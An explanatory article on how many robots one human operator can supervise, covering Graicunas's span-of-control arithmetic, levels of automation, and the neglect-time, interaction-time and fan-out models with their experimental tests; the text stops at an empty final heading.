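# Span of control for robot operators: neglect time, fan-out and the case for team models

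## What does "span of control" mean when the subordinates are robots?

Span of control is the number of subordinates one person can direct effectively. The term comes from management theory, where the subordinates are people. Since about 2000, engineers who work on drones, rescue robots and other remotely directed machines have asked how many robots one operator can direct. The operator is the person responsible for directing one or more robots, whether by steering one by hand or by giving ten of them destinations and checking on them occasionally.

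The standard measure of span of control for robots is fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can keep effective at once. The estimate comes from comparing how long an operator can leave a robot alone (neglect time) with how long the operator needs to put it right again. Some researchers think this is a poor way to look at capable machines and prefer to describe them as teammates. Both views draw on older ideas about managers, automation and attention.

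### Why managers have few subordinates

Armies have long put only a few officers under each commander. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that most people can handle between three and six others, with groups of three near the top of an organisation and groups of six near the bottom. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to give this rule of thumb a theoretical basis in a 1933 paper, which Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*.

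Graicunas thought that a boss who counts only subordinates underestimates what the job involves. In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry, which creates six relationships. Two are Tom's dealings with each man alone. Two more are his dealings with each man while the other is present, which count separately because people behave differently in company. The last two are what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which Tom has to bear in mind if he wants them to work together while he is away.

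The general formula follows the same steps. With n subordinates there are n single relationships and n(n − 1) relationships between one subordinate and another. Tom may also meet each subordinate together with any of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible groups of the others, which adds n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1). The total is n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1), or 44 relationships for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six. Hiring a fifth person increases the group's working capacity by 25 percent and the number of relationships by 127 percent. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates, and most probably only four.

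Graicunas's arithmetic is right, but it counts every relationship that could arise, regardless of how often it does or how much time it takes. He conceded that he had no way to weight them. His limit of four subordinates is also circular, because he assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 involving groups, which are exactly the figures for four subordinates. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect the supervisor's burden to grow faster than the number of subordinates, but no independent reason to stop at four.

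Lyndall Urwick, a British management writer who had helped Graicunas with the paper, brought the idea to a wide audience in "The Manager's Span of Control", a 1956 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011) describes the article as a reply to people who wanted flatter organisations. Urwick accepted that fewer layers of management save money and push initiative downward, but thought that the confusion and indecision under an overstretched boss often outweighed these benefits. According to the biographical article *Lyndall F. Urwick*, his rule was that nobody can directly supervise more than five, or at most six, "subordinates whose work interlocks". The economist Herbert Simon doubted that the principle had a sound theoretical basis. One difficulty is that small spans mean more layers, and every layer delays decisions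 too.

Managers in the United States had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier, according to survey figures from the polling company Gallup reported in Harter's *Span of Control*. The median was still about five or six. A minority of very large teams pulls the average up, and 13 percent of managers have 25 or more direct reports. These figures describe what organisations do, which may differ from what works best.

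For robots, the important part of Urwick's rule is that it applies only when the subordinates' work interlocks. Graicunas had already made an exception for routine jobs in which subordinates have little to do with each other. His example was the general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War, who had six subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades and had no regular dealings with each other. In *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974), Urwick made a similar exception for the lowest level of supervision, where groups of workers repeat one operation and their work is checked mostly through output figures.

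Robots mapping separate fields have no social relationships with one another, so most of Graicunas's terms disappear and only n remains. The operator is then limited by time and attention. The other terms return as mechanical interactions once robots share a corridor or hand work to one another.

### Directing a machine without steering it

One person can't run several robots while steering every movement by joystick. Supervisory control makes it possible by having the person set goals and step in at intervals while the machine handles moment-to-moment control. To take a nut off a bolt with a remote arm under manual control, an operator guides each turn of the wrist. Under supervisory control, she places the gripper on the nut and presses a button, and the arm's computer turns, pulls, tests whether the nut has come free, and repeats until it has. Meanwhile, she can watch or do something else.

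*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the work of flying an unmanned aircraft into nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable in flight. The next is navigation, which includes following waypoints, arriving on time and staying out of forbidden airspace. The outermost loop is the mission, in which the operator monitors the sensors and decides how to respond. A fourth task, checking that the aircraft's systems are healthy, continues in the background and suffers first when the operator is busy. The inner loops take strict priority because the aircraft must stay in the air to carry out its mission. An operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the other tasks, and Cummings and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who were overloaded or attended to the wrong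 loop.

A machine can take over more or less of each loop. Engineers describe how much with levels of automation, and the best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten of them. Cummings and colleagues merged these into six:

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
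| II | Lists all the options | Chooses one |
| III | Offers a selection of options | Chooses one |
| IV | Proposes one option and waits (management by consent) | Approves it or refuses |
| V | Proposes one option and acts after a set time (management by exception) | Vetoes it or lets it pass |
| VI | Decides and acts alone | Takes no part in the decision |

The level can differ from loop to loop. A drone on autopilot may be at level VI for stability and level I for deciding what to photograph.

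Higher levels of automation generally go with larger spans. Cummings and colleagues compared earlier simulator studies, all of which had fully automated the innermost control loop. With some help in navigation and management by consent for the mission, one person handled at most four or five vehicles well. Counts of eight to twelve appeared only where the computer went ahead unless the operator objected, or did not need permission at all, in navigation or in the mission. This evidence is only suggestive, because Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels after the fact, to experiments with different tasks. The largest counts for unmanned vehicles also came from cruise missiles and other one-way weapons, which fly fast and leave little time for anyone to intervene.

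A higher level of automation does not always help, either. The comparison includes experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four aircraft, in which operators did better when they had to approve each plan than when they could only veto it. People who mostly see correct proposals tend to stop checking them, a habit psychologists call automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system was running under management by exception, so operators formally had the final say, but they had only about 15 seconds to veto. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training on a very complex system.

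Those operators lacked situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley split it into three levels, each of which depends on the one before. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies these levels to people who look after self-driving vehicles from a distance. Perception is noticing the relevant cue, such as an aircraft's fuel reading that is dropping too fast. Comprehension is working out that a headwind explains it. Projection is seeing that the aircraft won't make it home on its present route.

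Automation frees an operator to attend to other robots, but it also removes the regular contact that keeps the operator's situation awareness current. An operator who leaves a drone alone for ten minutes has ten minutes of its history to catch up on when something goes wrong, and with six drones there are six histories. A large span of control is therefore useful only if the operator can regain situation awareness quickly enough to act.

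### Two people for one aircraft

Two early drones, the US Air Force's Predator and the smaller Shadow, each needed a crew of two. One person usually flew the aircraft and the other worked the cameras and sensors, according to *Teams*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction. Robin Murphy, who studied rescue robots in the field, argued that each ground robot needed at least two operators because of the demands of the task, the shape of the robot and the need to protect them.

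Two is only the crew at a given moment, and a patrol that lasts day and night needs shifts. In *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a briefing for the US Air Force, Mathewson (2009) counted ten pilots for each round-the-clock patrol. Fifty patrols took 500 pilots, and another 70 flew aircraft to and from their stations. Demand was also climbing steeply. According to the same briefing, hours of airborne surveillance for the American command that covers the Middle East rose by 1,431 percent between 2001 and 2008.

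Designers therefore wanted to invert the ratio, from several people per vehicle to several vehicles per person. Mathewson's model was a container port. A conventional harbour used four operators per crane, while an automated one used one operator for six cranes, a 24-fold gain. The hoped-for gain for aircraft was smaller. If one pilot could fly up to four aircraft, the fifty patrols would need 250 pilots instead of 570. This 56 percent saving is less than the 75 percent expected from a four-to-one ratio because each control station would cover only two patrols and one aircraft in transit, keeping the rest of its capacity for surges.

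*Now, the Predator Four-Ship*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an Air Force test around 2005 in which one pilot flew four Predators at once. The pilot could engage a target with one aircraft while the other three circled. But each Predator still had its own sensor operator, so the four aircraft needed five people instead of the usual eight. The pilot's span of control was four, but the operation as a whole used more people than aircraft. Any claim about how many robots one person can run therefore depends on which people's work is counted.

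Four years later, the Air Force still flew one Predator with one crew from one ground station, and its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, wanted pilots to fly several, according to an *Air Force Times* article relayed by the trade site SatNews (Hoffman, 2009). StrategyPage (2009) blamed resistance inside the Air Force to replacing pilots with drones. Cummings and colleagues had also called the insistence on hand flying more a cultural problem than a technological one. Culture may well explain the hand flying, but it doesn't explain the four sensor operators.

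Cost was the most obvious motive. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* called for more autonomy "to reduce the manpower burden" and to rely less on fast, continuous communication links. Another motive was reach, since several robots can search or watch an area better than one. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) described future swarms of partly autonomous aircraft supervised by a single operator.

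### Servants and teammates

Both motives come from the scarcity of human attention, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, set out to measure in their 2003 paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They call a fully autonomous robot an "ultimately marginal goal", since people want machines that do what they want when they want it. "We are interested in effective servants," they write. Such a robot gets a lot done for each minute of its operator's time, so the designer's job is to lengthen the periods in which the operator can ignore the robot and shorten the periods in which she can't. The number of robots one person can run follows from this, because attention that one robot does not use is available for another.

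In the rival view, the robot is a teammate, a machine that shares a goal with people, holds a role and adjusts its work to theirs. Whether any current machine qualifies is disputed. The survey chapter *Teams* asked whether a robot is "a peer, an assistant, or a slave" but left the question open, treating it as a matter of organisation, alongside who may give orders and who settles conflicts. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, goes further and holds that the people and autonomous agents in a human-autonomy team must build a shared understanding of their surroundings. Situation awareness is then no longer the operator's alone, and some of the communication between person and machine becomes part of the job.

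How we judge the time an operator spends with a robot depends on whether we see the robot as a servant or a teammate. Say a rescue worker spends five minutes with a robot going over its map of a collapsed building, and they end up searching a different stairwell. If the robot is a servant, those five minutes are demand on the operator that a better interface would have cut to one. But if it is a teammate, the exchange may have been the most useful thing either of them did that hour.

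## How do neglect time and interaction time give a number of robots?

An engineer can use a single robot to estimate both durations that determine fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its effectiveness drops below an accepted minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance, including time to think. If a robot manages alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to three more robots like it during those 90 seconds. The main difficulty is deciding what to count in each duration.

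### Leaving a robot alone

Olsen and Goodrich explain neglect with a toy world, a field of trees and rocks with a robot in the upper left corner and a target in the lower right. The operator gives the robot a compass direction and a distance. The robot drives until it covers the distance or meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. In their drawing, the route to the target has three straight legs, so the operator gives three commands and can do something else between them.

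To judge how the robot is doing, she needs a measure of effectiveness, in this case the speed at which it approaches the target. This measure describes only the present moment and can be badly wrong, because a robot may be moving quickly towards the target but into a dead end that it will have to back out of. Total time to the target would be a better measure, but nobody knows it until the task is over.

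On a single leg, the robot's effectiveness stays level while it drives and drops to zero when it stops. The stopping time varies because the robot may drift into a tree or its odometer may be off. Average effectiveness over many legs therefore declines gradually from its high point just after a command, the longer the operator stays away. This decline is the robot's neglect tolerance, and its graph is the neglect curve. The neglect time is the point at which the curve falls to the lowest effectiveness the operator will accept.

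The curve depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. A larger field gives the same curve if trees and rocks are equally dense, because the robot meets them just as often. Denser obstacles make the curve steeper, and moving vehicles, rough ground or faulty sensors can too. A neglect time of 90 seconds is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the terrain.

One way to measure neglect time is to put the robot and its goal in random places, start the robot and time how long it makes progress. Olsen and Goodrich found that this doesn't quite match real use, because people often step in before the robot has stopped, especially if they don't trust it.

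### From two durations to one number

Robot attention demand (RAD) is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

With an interaction time of 30 seconds and a neglect time of 90, this is 30/120, or 0.25. The operator's free time (FT) is the remaining share, 1 − RAD, or 0.75. Fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that fit into her whole time:

FO = 1 / RAD = (IT + NT) / IT = 120/30 = 4

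The operator's schedule shows why four is the limit. She attends to robot A for the first 30 seconds, then to B, C and D for 30 seconds each, and finishes with D at second 120. A can be left alone for 90 seconds, from second 30 to second 120, so she returns to it just in time. With a fifth robot, she would not return until second 150, and A would have spent 30 seconds below the minimum.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same figure by counting the interactions that fit into one neglect time. Three fit, and the robot the operator has just left makes four, so fan-out is NT/IT + 1. Fractions round down, so a neglect time of 80 seconds, which would give 3.67, means three robots with a little time to spare. Crandall and colleagues call the result an upper bound and apply it only to robots that are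 alike and independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance.

If the operator steers the robot continuously, neglect time is close to zero, attention demand is close to 1, and she can run only one robot.

Engineers often have to solve these formulas for interaction time, because much of an interaction happens in the operator's head and can't be timed directly. If they know the neglect time and the free time, IT = NT(1 − FT)/FT, which in the example is 90 × 0.25/0.75, or 30 seconds. If they know the fan-out instead of the free time, IT = NT/(FO − 1), which is 90/3, or 30 seconds.

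Free time is hard to observe too, so experimenters give the operator a second task. Olsen and Goodrich imagine asking her to count purple-tailed bullfinches in the trees along the robot's route. If she finds more birds with a new interface and the robot arrives no later, the robot is taking less of her attention. Laboratory experiments more often use mental arithmetic. Because a count of birds or sums doesn't give free time in seconds, Olsen and Goodrich prefer to call the calculated quantity interaction effort, a number without units that can show whether one interface is less demanding than another.

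### Does the robot work while the operator attends to it?

A year later, Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command, whether or not the operator is watching. An operator who doubts the robot's odometer may watch it drive a whole leg. The robot is then active, but she isn't neglecting it. Their formula is

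FO = AT / IT, with AT = O × IT + NT

where O, for overlap, is the share of the interaction time during which the robot also works. Putting the two parts together gives FO = O + NT/IT. If the robot works throughout the interaction, O is 1 and the result is the same as before, four robots in the example. If the robot stands still while the operator deals with it, O is 0 and the result is NT/IT, or three.

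The operator can still manage all four robots, going round them in 120 seconds as described above. But one of them is always standing still while she attends to it, so only three are working at any moment. When robots stop for service, the activity-time formula gives the number at work and the neglect-time formula gives the number in the rotation.

Olsen and Wood illustrate overlap with a car and a factory robot. A car is nearly always moving while its driver steers, so O is about 1. It can hardly be left alone, so activity time is barely longer than interaction time and fan-out is about 1. A factory robot does nothing during its setup, so O is 0, but it may then run for months. If one day of setup is followed by 60 days of work, fan-out is 60 calculated from activity time and 61 from neglect time, a negligible difference.

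The difference between the two formulas matters a good deal when fan-out is low. The activity-time formula can give a fan-out below 1, but the neglect-time formula can't, since even a robot that needs constant attention counts as one robot. For example, a robot that works for half of a 30-second interaction and then for another 10 seconds alone has an activity time of 25 seconds and a fan-out of 0.83, which means that the operator can't keep even one robot working all the time. Olsen and Wood measured a fan-out of 0.89 for fast and rather stupid simulated robots.

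Activity time is also easier to record. It runs from the operator's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, so nobody has to judge where her attention was. The experimenter still has to recognise progress, which is easy if the robot stops at obstacles and harder if it takes sensible detours.

### Measuring fan-out directly

There are two ways to find fan-out without calculating it from the durations. One is to look for a performance plateau. The experimenter has people do the same task with one robot, then two, then three and so on, and plots how much they get done. The curve rises until the operator has no attention left. After that, more robots add nothing, and may make things worse if they keep asking for help. The plateau shows directly what extra robots are worth, but finding it is slow. Each team size needs many trials to even out differences between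 people and tasks, and Olsen and Wood say a realistic task can take from 20 minutes to several hours.

The easier method is to give the operator far more robots than she can handle, count at regular intervals how many are active, and take the average. This needs only one set of trials. The surplus robots may distract her a little, but Olsen and Wood think this does no harm when the purpose is to compare interfaces. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) point out a more serious weakness, which is that the count includes any robot that is doing something, useful or not. The count also can't exceed the number of robots supplied, so it comes out too low if the operator could have handled more.

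Both methods go wrong when the operator could handle more robots than the task can use. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. If the field has two targets, a third robot has nowhere useful to go, however good the interface is. Crowding has the same effect. When Olsen and Wood started all their simulated robots in one corner of a maze, the robots blocked each other, and people concentrated on those in front and left the rest behind. This made fan-out look low, though the interface was not the cause. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze solved the problem but made the simulation less realistic.

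Hiding the unexplored parts of the maze also kept more robots busy, because they had to search everywhere. When the whole map was visible, they only had to reach known targets, which kept few of them busy. Even with the map hidden, the average number of active robots fell towards the end of each run as the unsearched area shrank. An average over a whole run therefore partly reflects how soon the job was finished.

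### What fills the interaction time

Pressing buttons is usually a small part of interaction time. Olsen and Wood divide the whole into four:

- **Monitoring and selection:** looking over the robots and deciding which one needs attention next.
- **Context switching:** recalling what that robot was doing and finding out what has gone wrong.
- **Problem solving:** working out what it should do now.
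- **Command expression:** turning the decision into clicks, joystick movements or typed instructions.

Problem solving depends mostly on the task and on how clever the robot is, and having other robots elsewhere changes it little. The same is true of command expression. Olsen and Goodrich think much of the effort in expressing commands comes from interfaces that make people translate what they want to happen in the world into control settings.

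Monitoring and selection do take longer with a larger team, because the operator has more robots to look over. Software can choose which robot the operator should attend to next. The simplest scheme presents each robot in turn, but a robot in trouble then has to wait. Another scheme ranks robots by how much they seem to need help, but the ranking can be wrong. If it is based on lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will keep appearing at the top when the best course is to abandon it. Having robots report their own faults works better. Lewis, Chien and colleagues argue in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* that such reports can eliminate the time spent monitoring for failures, leaving the operator to work through a queue of requests.

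Context switching is harder to automate. A front-mounted camera doesn't show what is beside or behind the robot, so the operator has to remember what is there or look again. If the robots differ, she also has to remember what the current one can do. Selecting the robot automatically may make context switching harder, since she doesn't know why the system chose it. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that context switching limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become.

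This makes the basic formula partly circular, because fan-out depends on interaction time and interaction time depends on the number of robots. Suppose that the 30 seconds in the running example consist of 22 seconds that never change and 2 seconds for each robot in the team. With four robots the total is still 30 seconds and the answer is still four. If engineers then lengthen the neglect time, the formula promises more than the operator can deliver:

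| Neglect time | Fan-out if IT stays at 30 s | Largest team if IT is 22 s plus 2 s per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 4 | 4 |
| 180 s | 7 | 6 |
| 360 s | 13 | 9 |

The two seconds are invented, and how fast interaction time grows depends partly on what it includes. When Olsen and Wood slowed down one type of simulated robot so that people could run more of them, the calculated interaction effort went up, which suggests growth. Crandall and Cummings, however, counted the time spent choosing a robot separately, as switching time, and included only orienting, deciding and expressing in interaction time. Defined that way, interaction time was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. An interaction time measured with one robot may therefore be accurate but leave out the time needed to choose among ten.

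### Longer neglect times that don't help

The easiest way to lengthen neglect time is to slow the robot down. At half speed, the robot in the field takes twice as long to reach the next tree, so neglect time goes from 90 to 180 seconds and fan-out from four to seven. But if the robots keep moving during service, seven at half speed cover as much ground as three and a half at full speed, which is less than the original four covered. If they stand still during service, six are moving at half speed instead of three at full speed, so both teams cover the same ground. In either case, the slower team needs three more robots and covers no more ground.

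Olsen and Wood's own figures show the same thing. Their "bounce" robots, which glance off obstacles, had a fan-out of 1.62 at the highest speed and 4.44 at a fifth of that speed. Multiplying fan-out by speed shows that the slow fleet covered only a little more than half as much ground per minute. But if the job is to look carefully, and success is measured by the number of rocks and trees studied on the way, a slow robot may do the job better as well as being able to be left alone for longer.

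Increasing neglect time can also increase interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in predicate logic, a formal logical notation. It might reason through a long job unaided, but the operator would first have to describe the world and the goal in that notation. If this took her 150 seconds and gave 300 seconds of neglect time, the robot would take up a third of her time instead of a quarter, and fan-out would drop from four to three.

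Reprogramming can have the same effect. A robot may run well alone for an hour because an engineer spent the morning changing its code. Olsen and Goodrich count this work as interaction too, and once it is included, many robots that seem highly autonomous turn out to need a great deal of attention. Researchers can choose how much of the engineer's time to add to the operator's, and published fan-out figures generally cover only the person at the controls during the run.

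### How the accepted minimum changes the answer

So far the accepted minimum has been fixed. Crandall and colleagues show what happens when it changes, using two curves for each robot. The neglect-impact curve shows how performance falls while the operator is busy elsewhere, and the interface-efficiency curve shows how it recovers once she comes back. Joined end to end, the curves form a sawtooth graph of the robot's performance over time.

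When the operator turns back to a robot, she needs a moment to see what is going on, and performance may keep falling during this switching interval before it starts to climb. She therefore has to return before the robot reaches the minimum. If the robot in the running example would reach it after 90 seconds and the switching interval is 10 seconds, she has to turn back after 80. Fan-out then drops from 4 to about 3.7, so in practice she can handle three robots instead of four.

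Different ways of controlling a robot give very different curves. With a joystick, performance recovers quickly but collapses as soon as the operator lets go. *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) describes experiments in which it fell to zero after about half a second, because the robot stopped when people took their hands off the joystick to use the mouse. A fully autonomous robot would have a flat neglect-impact curve, though perhaps at a lower level. Control schemes between these two have curves that slope downwards. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, with arithmetic or a second robot to occupy them between visits. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of capacity, while those that took one instruction per junction were at or near zero.

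A higher minimum for performance means shorter neglect times and fewer robots. Suppose that a robot's performance falls steadily from 100 percent to 50 percent over 90 seconds, and that 30 seconds of attention restore it. An operator who accepts 50 percent can run four robots, which average about 75 percent each and together do the work of three robots at full performance. If she insists on 75 percent, she has to return after 45 seconds. If she still needs 30 seconds each time, fan-out is 2.5, so she can run two robots, which average about 88 percent each and together do the work of 1.75. The lower minimum gets more done overall, but it would be a bad choice if a robot at 50 percent were likely to drive into someone.

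A fan-out of four therefore applies only at a particular standard of performance, and two studies that set different standards can correctly report different numbers for the same robot. Crandall and colleagues suggest plotting attention demand against average performance as the minimum acceptable performance varies, so that a designer can see how much more attention each gain in performance requires. One way of controlling the robot is clearly better if it gives higher performance for less attention in every setting, but often neither does. When they tested a real robot in a condemned building, giving it instructions one junction at a time produced better performance, while waypoints needed less of the operator's attention.

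### Robots that differ

For a mixed team, no single ratio gives the number of robots, but the team's total attention demand is still the sum of each robot's demand. If the total is more than 1, the robots need more time than the operator has, and the team can't work. A total of 1 or less doesn't guarantee that the team will work.

Suppose robot A has a neglect time of 20 seconds and an interaction time of 5 seconds, and robot B has a neglect time of 200 seconds and an interaction time of 50 seconds. Each takes up 0.2 of the operator's time, or 0.4 in total, so she should be idle more than half the time. But each interaction with B keeps her busy for 50 seconds, and A can be neglected for only 20. Even if she attends to A just before starting on B, A spends 30 seconds below the minimum acceptable performance before she is free.

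She can keep A above the minimum if she can interrupt her work on B. She gives B 20 seconds, A 5, B another 20, A 5, and B its last 10, so B is ready after 60 seconds instead of 50. Scheduling theorists call this preemption. Mau and Dolan's *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* defines it as putting a task on hold and later resuming it at the point of interruption. Not every task allows it. In the paper's example, an operator who breaks off while a robot is picking up a soil sample may have to begin again. If B's 50 seconds have to be continuous, no schedule keeps both robots above the minimum, however much spare time the operator has on average. Even when she can interrupt, each return to B requires another context switch.

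Crandall and colleagues propose a stricter test that rules out this case. Each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to interact with all the other robots in the team. Robot A fails because its neglect time is 20 seconds and robot B needs 50 seconds of interaction. For identical robots, the test gives the same answer as the fan-out formula.

The test is sometimes too strict for mixed teams because it assumes that the operator visits every other robot before coming back. Suppose two robots replace B, and each needs 15 seconds of attention and can then run for 200. Together they need 30 seconds, which is longer than A can run unattended, so the team fails the test. But the operator can attend to A, then one of the others, then A again, then the remaining one, without any robot running out of time. A only needs to run unattended for as long as the longest single job that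 might keep the operator away.

### Averages and bad luck

All of these calculations use average durations, but real robots need help at irregular times. Mau and Dolan point out that averages leave out the moments when several robots need help at once. Total downtime then depends on the order in which the operator helps them. If one robot needs 10 minutes of attention and another needs 5, starting with the longer job leaves them out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, or 25 in total. Starting with the shorter job reduces the total to 20.

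Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found by mathematical analysis and simulation that, when tasks vary in length or robots differ, the largest manageable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate. She therefore calls fan-out a lower bound, whereas Crandall and colleagues call it an upper bound. They probably differ because they define "manageable" differently. If a team of identical robots is larger than the fan-out, the robots together need more time than the operator has, so some must spend time below the minimum performance while they wait. Such a team may still get more done than a smaller one whose robots never wait.

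The formula remains in everyday use, although Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, conclude that models based on neglect time overestimate fan-out. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used it to choose fleet sizes for an experiment in which professional pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. They expected three kinds of interaction:

| Interaction | Operator's time | How often each drone needs it |
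|---|---|---|
| Take-off after charging | 5 s | once in 526 s |
| Manual control after a warning or loss of GPS | 38 s | once in 1,050 s |
| Replanning the route | 51 s | once in 1,050 s |

Together, the rates mean that each drone needs attention about once every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds, so one pilot could handle 263/24.8, or about 10.6 drones. Xu and colleagues call this an upper bound, since poor connections and real danger would lengthen interactions and shorten the time between them. They regard five to ten drones as the practical range. Their caution is justified because each drone takes 9.4 percent of the pilot's time. Ten drones therefore take 94 percent, and almost any two alarms close together will leave one drone waiting.

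A low average workload doesn't rule out waiting either. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots difficult tasks with little human steering, estimates the workload for one person looking after ten robots. In the most demanding task, which involves a test tube, each robot runs for 1,365 seconds and takes 42 seconds of the operator's time. Ten robots would keep the operator busy 31 percent of the time, and by the average alone she could run about 32. The paper warns that such averages set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Even with ten robots, one that called for help at a random moment would have to wait about a quarter of the time because the operator was busy with another.

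## How well does the formula predict what operators manage?

Most tests of the fan-out formula have used volunteers, often students, directing simulated robots. Simulation lets researchers change the robots, the surroundings or the interface one at a time. But simulated robots rarely break down or fall into holes, so people may trust them more than they would trust real ones.

### Three kinds of robot, one interface

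Olsen and Wood could not time interactions, so they tested the formula indirectly. They built three kinds of simulated robot to search a maze for targets. The "simple" robot drove straight at its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, and the "plan" robot could sense a short way around itself and find a path. People directed all three by dragging a small square to where the robot should go. If interaction time depends on the interface, it should be the same for all three robots, and so should interaction effort, calculated here as activity time divided by fan-out.

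In the early sessions, some of the paid students made little effort, and videotapes showed that they could easily have kept more robots busy. Olsen and Wood switched to "robo-races", in which eight people competed at identical workstations for cash prizes. Each competitor had 18 robots and 10 targets to find, and fan-out was the average number of robots active at once.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Effort, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Effort, 22% obstacles | Effort, 35% obstacles, small display |
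|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 | 3.63 |

In the denser maze, people kept three and a half times as many plan robots active as simple ones, but interaction effort hardly changed. In the sparser maze, the robots ran for longer and fan-out rose, as expected, and the differences in effort were again not statistically significant. Effort there was still a quarter higher for bounce robots than for plan robots, and a real difference of that size could have gone undetected with only eight competitors.

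Interaction effort equals the average time between commands if every spell of robot activity starts with a command. Suppose that an operator gives 200 commands in 600 seconds and each keeps a robot active for 12 seconds. That makes 2,400 seconds of robot activity, or an average of four active robots. Interaction effort is then 12/4, or 3 seconds, and the time between commands is 600/200, also 3 seconds. The pace at which people gave commands therefore stayed constant in the races.

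The formula needs a steady pace because it assumes each interaction takes a fixed amount of effort. But this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because Olsen and Wood calculated the effort from fan-outs they had already measured. That calculation also made the prizes important, because an interface appears to require more effort if the operator daydreams between commands.

The pattern did not hold when fan-out was close to 1. Olsen and Wood reduced the display from 1600 × 1200 pixels to 800 × 600, so that people had to scroll around the maze. Effort rose by about 25 percent for the bounce and plan robots, as expected with a worse interface, but by 46 percent for the simple ones. Fan-out for the simple robots was only 1.12, and their operators spent nearly all their time entering commands and very little planning. Effort rose similarly when the simple robots were very fast. It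 was not quite constant for bounce robots either, rising from about 2.5 to 3.5 as they slowed down.

Olsen and Wood first timed randomly placed robots without a user. These neglect times were much longer than those in actual use, partly because people stepped in early, as Olsen and Goodrich had also found. People also set nearer goals than the robots could have handled, and the researchers had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with the operator's attention. An engineer who times a robot by itself is therefore likely to overestimate how many robots one operator can manage.

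### From one robot to three

A stricter test is to predict a team's performance before anyone has run the team. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) did this for teams of three robots in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, and Crandall and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2005. They first measured how a robot's performance fell during neglect and recovered with attention, by having 13 people guide a simulated robot while doing arithmetic or managing a second robot. The robots used one of two control schemes. In the point-to-point scheme, the operator told the robot what to do at the next junction. In the region-of-interest scheme, the operator placed a marker on the map and the robot planned its own route there.

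The researchers then calculated how long one person with three robots would take to collect nine goals. They looked for the combination of neglect and interaction times that gave the best average performance within the operator's available time, assuming that people would find this combination themselves. They converted the average performance into a speed and divided the distance by it to predict the time. For example, robots performing at 50 percent approach their goals at 15 inches a second instead of the maximum 30.

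A second group of 24 people (23 in the 2003 paper) then ran the three-robot teams. The teams ranged from three point-to-point robots to three region-of-interest robots, in mazes of three levels of difficulty. Predicted and actual times were close in the easier mazes, although there was too little data for statistical significance. In the hardest mazes, teams made up mostly of point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted.

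The operators of those teams reduced their workload by posting robots in different parts of the maze, waiting for a goal to appear near one of them and ignoring the others. The researchers compare this strategy to a zone defence in sport. It worked because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the calculation assumed each robot had a separate job.

Even so, the predicted ranking of the teams almost matched the actual one. A designer with data from single robots would have chosen the right control scheme, but could not have safely promised a finishing time. The calculation also correctly indicated overload. Its predictions were wrong in the cases where it showed no benefit from a third robot, but operators in those cases did have more than they could handle by ordinary means.

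### What happens as the team grows

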